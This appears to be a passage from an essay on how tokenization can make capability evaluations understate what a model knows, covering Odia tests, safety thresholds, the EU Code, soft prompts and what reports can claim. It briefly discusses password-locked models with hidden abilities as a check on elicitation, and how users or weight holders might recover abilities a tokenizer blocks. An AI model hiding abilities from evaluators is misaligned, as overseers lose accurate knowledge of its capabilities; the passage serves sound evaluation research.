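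Some developers also report scores in other languages. Anthropic lists multilingual tasks among the areas in which it tested Claude Opus 5 in 2026. A reader's summary of the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, gives a score of 92.9% on MILU, a test in Indian languages. The model lost 7.1 points for all reasons combined, so encoding problems can't have lowered its average by more than that. An average can still hide one weak language. On a test that gave ten languages equal weight, nine perfect scores and one score of 29% would also average 92.9%.

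### From a low score to a missing ability

The argument that a low score shows a missing ability depends on three premises:

1. The best score found is close to the best score attainable.
2. The methods tried vary everything that could limit the score.
3. The encoding of the questions is not a limit.

If all three premises are true and the test measures the ability in question, the model lacks the ability. The third premise is part of the second, but it is listed separately because it is easy to overlook.

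Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on a multiple-choice test in Odia. The model uses Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, which has no Odia tokens, and no prompt scores above 31%. The last 30 prompts bring no improvement, so another prompt of the same kind probably won't help either. But all 50 prompts contained the same questions, split into the same fragments. The scores would have levelled off whether the model didn't know the answers or couldn't read the questions. Trying more prompts supports the first premise, but only for this encoding, and doesn't test the other two.

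A few kinds of prompt change the encoding indirectly. GPT-3.5 added more accurately when the prompt led it to rewrite the numbers with commas, and a model that can run code can normalize a file before reading it. One prompt like this tests the third premise better than dozens of rewordings, but the model still has to read or copy the original correctly.

METR's categories fit some tokenizer problems well. Failures caused by decomposed accents are spurious, because converting the text to NFC fixes them for every task. METR's list of bugs also includes difficulties that affect the model but didn't matter to the people who tried the same task. Failures caused by missing Odia tokens are harder to classify. They would be spurious by METR's definition if light fine-tuning on unrelated Odia text fixed them, but an evaluator could reasonably call them real if the fix took a new vocabulary and months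 of training.

Whatever the category, the evaluator first has to notice the tokenization problem. Someone who has never looked at the tokens can honestly declare that they know of no easy improvement, even if changing one line of code would raise the score. METR recommends that another team try to improve the score afterwards, but this helps only if that team changes the encoding.

METR also suggests checking the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden abilities are known in advance. Evaluators could run a similar check for tokenizers by testing a model with a swapped vocabulary, such as the version of Mistral NeMo that lost most of its maths score. If they concluded that this model was bad at maths, their procedure would have failed the check.

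### Thresholds and comparisons between models

Safety decisions often depend on whether a score is below a threshold, so an evaluator may not need to find the exact loss from the encoding. It may be enough to show that even a large loss wouldn't matter. Suppose that a score of 70% would call for safeguards and the model scores 55%. The evaluator allows 4 points for chance and 6 for better prompts:

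55 + 4 + 6 = 65

This is below 70, so the developer might conclude that the model is safe. But if the encoding might be costing the model another 10 points, the total is 75, and the test can't support that conclusion. Simply adding the allowances is cautious, because a better prompt might recover some of the same points as a better encoding. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Tokenization can also distort comparisons between models. Under the EU Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A developer who meets all the conditions doesn't need independent external evaluators for that model. If the two models have different tokenizers, though, the new one could encode more knowledge and still score no higher because its tokenizer makes the questions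 harder to process. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors, and an evaluator could include the tokenizer's possible effect in that margin.

### Soft prompts

One way to search for better prompts is to use soft prompts, which replace the written instruction with vectors that training adjusts directly. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes using them to measure how far a model is from a given behaviour. The method inserts n vectors among the ordinary tokens, runs the model on training examples, and adjusts those vectors to reduce the model's loss while keeping the network's weights fixed.

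For a model M, a set of examples D and a target loss T, Nordby defines the distance to the behaviour as

C(M, D, T) = min{n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T},

where L is the loss after training with n vectors. This is the smallest number of vectors that achieves the target. A behaviour that needs one vector is easy for the model to produce, and one that needs hundreds is much less accessible.

Nordby tested this on small models. One with 70 million parameters had a loss of 19.1 on the task of repeating a single token indefinitely. One trained vector reduced the loss to 1.81, and four reduced it to 0.0004. Chess was much harder. Reducing the same model's loss from 2.99 to 0.99 took about 512 vectors, and even a model with 160 million parameters and 1,024 vectors struggled to produce legal moves.

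These results suggest that the models had little chess ability to elicit. Nordby notes in a footnote that they may instead have had some ability but couldn't connect it to the notation. The games were in long algebraic notation, which writes e2e4 where most chess writing has e4. A soft prompt might not be able to make the model convert the notation and play well at the same time. Repeating the experiment with ordinary notation would be a simple check.

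Nordby argues that soft prompts can access any feature of a network trained by gradient descent, because gradient descent also finds the soft prompts' vectors. But the tokenizer is outside the network, and a soft prompt doesn't change how the tokenizer encodes the question. A soft prompt, like any other prompt, therefore can't help a model distinguish the two Python programs whose indentation the tokenizer erased. If the tokenizer gives two inputs different but unfamiliar tokens, a soft prompt might help the model interpret them, but Nordby's experiments didn't test this.

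Conditional soft prompts, which Nordby also describes, are a partial exception. A small extra network produces their vectors from other information, such as the chess players' ratings. If that network received the original characters of a question, it could pass on what the tokenizer had erased. It would then be a second way of encoding the question, much like the added network that reads text as pictures.

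Studies of ordinary fine-tuning generally find that a little training can bring out skills that a wide search of prompts has missed. Nordby prefers soft prompts for evaluation because changing the weights may also add skills the model didn't have. With either method, the evaluator still has to check which tokens the model receives for each question.

### What users can change

Someone who uses a model through a company's website has the same tokenizer as the evaluator. If the tokenizer makes every prompt fail for the evaluator, every prompt will fail for this user too. The network may contain the knowledge, but that doesn't make an attacker more dangerous if they can't get it out. This is a good reason to care more about what users can achieve than about what the weights contain.

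But a user may be able to achieve a higher score than the one on the original questions. The Odia evaluator left every question in Odia, while a user could translate the questions into English with another program. Someone whose file contains decomposed accents could copy the text from another source. The relevant limit is therefore the best score across all the encodings a determined user could produce. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users vary widely in technical ability, but translating a question takes very little skill.

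Users can change more when they have better access to the model:

| Access | Rewrite or translate the question | Fine-tune the model | Change the tokens or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, text only | Yes | No | No |
| Hosted, with a fine-tuning service | Yes | Within the developer's limits | No |
| Downloaded or stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The argument that everyone has the same tokenizer fails once people can download the weights, because they can then change the tokenizer. Adding tokens can take only minutes, and a small company can convert even a large model to bytes. Under METR's protocol, a decision to release a model's weights must allow for the fine-tuning others might do, and the same reasoning applies to new vocabularies. Shah and colleagues add that someone might steal the weights of a hosted model, so a developer who relies on its tokenizer to block an ability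 also has to keep the weights secure.

### Tests in English

Most published tests for dangerous abilities appear to be in English, where tokenization usually hurts a model's performance only slightly. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack in English, an evaluator has little reason to attribute the failure entirely to the tokenizer.

Questions in English may still contain exponents, long numbers and code, which some tokenizers handle badly. Technical questions are worth checking individually, because an average over a mostly verbal test could hide a large drop in score on a few of them.

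The test's format also affects how much a low score proves. When a multiple-choice test requires an immediate answer, the model can't rewrite a badly encoded question. Tests that give it tools and time are less vulnerable to bad encodings. Shah and colleagues also describe human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a difficult task. Participants can rephrase a question or type it differently when an answer makes no sense, so a single bad encoding is less likely to determine the result.

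Low scores are becoming rarer for the strongest models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably complete all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's main test suite, and developers have released more capable models since then. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, its tokenizer evidently didn't prevent it. The argument from a low score now applies mostly to smaller models, including many with downloadable weights, and to tests in less common languages.

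### Low scores in less common languages

In those languages, an evaluator might mistake a tokenizer problem for ignorance of the subject. Suppose a model does badly on a Kannada exam about the history of Karnataka, the state where most Kannada speakers live. A researcher reports that the model knows little about the region's history, and the developer responds by collecting more history books. If the model could already answer most of the questions in English, the developer would do better to add Kannada tokens to the vocabulary or collect general Kannada text.

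This happens with ordinary messages as well as exams. Qwen labelled romanized health messages much better after GPT-4o converted them to their native scripts, so its original score would have been poor evidence that it didn't know how to recognize a medical emergency.

Evaluators can just as easily blame the tokenizer for a real lack of knowledge. Llama 3.3 did much worse on medical questions in Arabic than in English, but its token count is a poor explanation, since DeepSeek-V3.2 split Arabic into about as many tokens and did almost as well in Arabic as in English.

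Which score to report depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network recommends that test conditions resemble real use as far as practical. If the purpose is to measure how well a model serves people who write in Odia, the low Odia score is the right one, whatever its cause. An English score would make the service look better than it is. If the purpose is to measure what the model knows, the best score in any language or encoding is more informative. Reporting both would show the developer how much the Odia score might rise without teaching the model any new facts.

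### What a report can claim

For the Odia test, where the best score was 31%, this table gives the strongest claim that each additional test would justify. Each row includes the tests in the rows above it, and each claim assumes that the new test doesn't improve the score.

| Testing | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| One prompt | "The model scored 31% on these questions with this prompt." |
| Many prompts, chosen on separate questions | "We found no prompt that scored higher. People who ask similar questions in Odia will probably get similar results." |
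| A record of the tokens, and the same questions in English | "The model also does badly in English, which it reads well, so Odia's encoding is probably not the main cause." |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated questions in both languages | "Light training did not reveal the knowledge either. The model probably lacks most of it." |
| New Odia tokens, trained with the network frozen | "Better tokens did not help. Someone with the weights would probably have to teach the model these facts." |

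If the model does much better in English, the third claim becomes "The model knows many of these facts but can't use them reliably in Odia." The evaluator should then drop any claim that the ability is absent, even if no Odia prompt scores above 31%.

All of these claims are qualified with "probably" or limited to what the evaluator tried, because an untested method might still work. If two questions with different answers reach the model as identical tokens, however, the evaluator can state that no instruction, soft prompt or fine-tuning will make the model answer both reliably from those tokens. The model may still know both answers, which the evaluator can test by asking the questions in a form that the tokenizer preserves.
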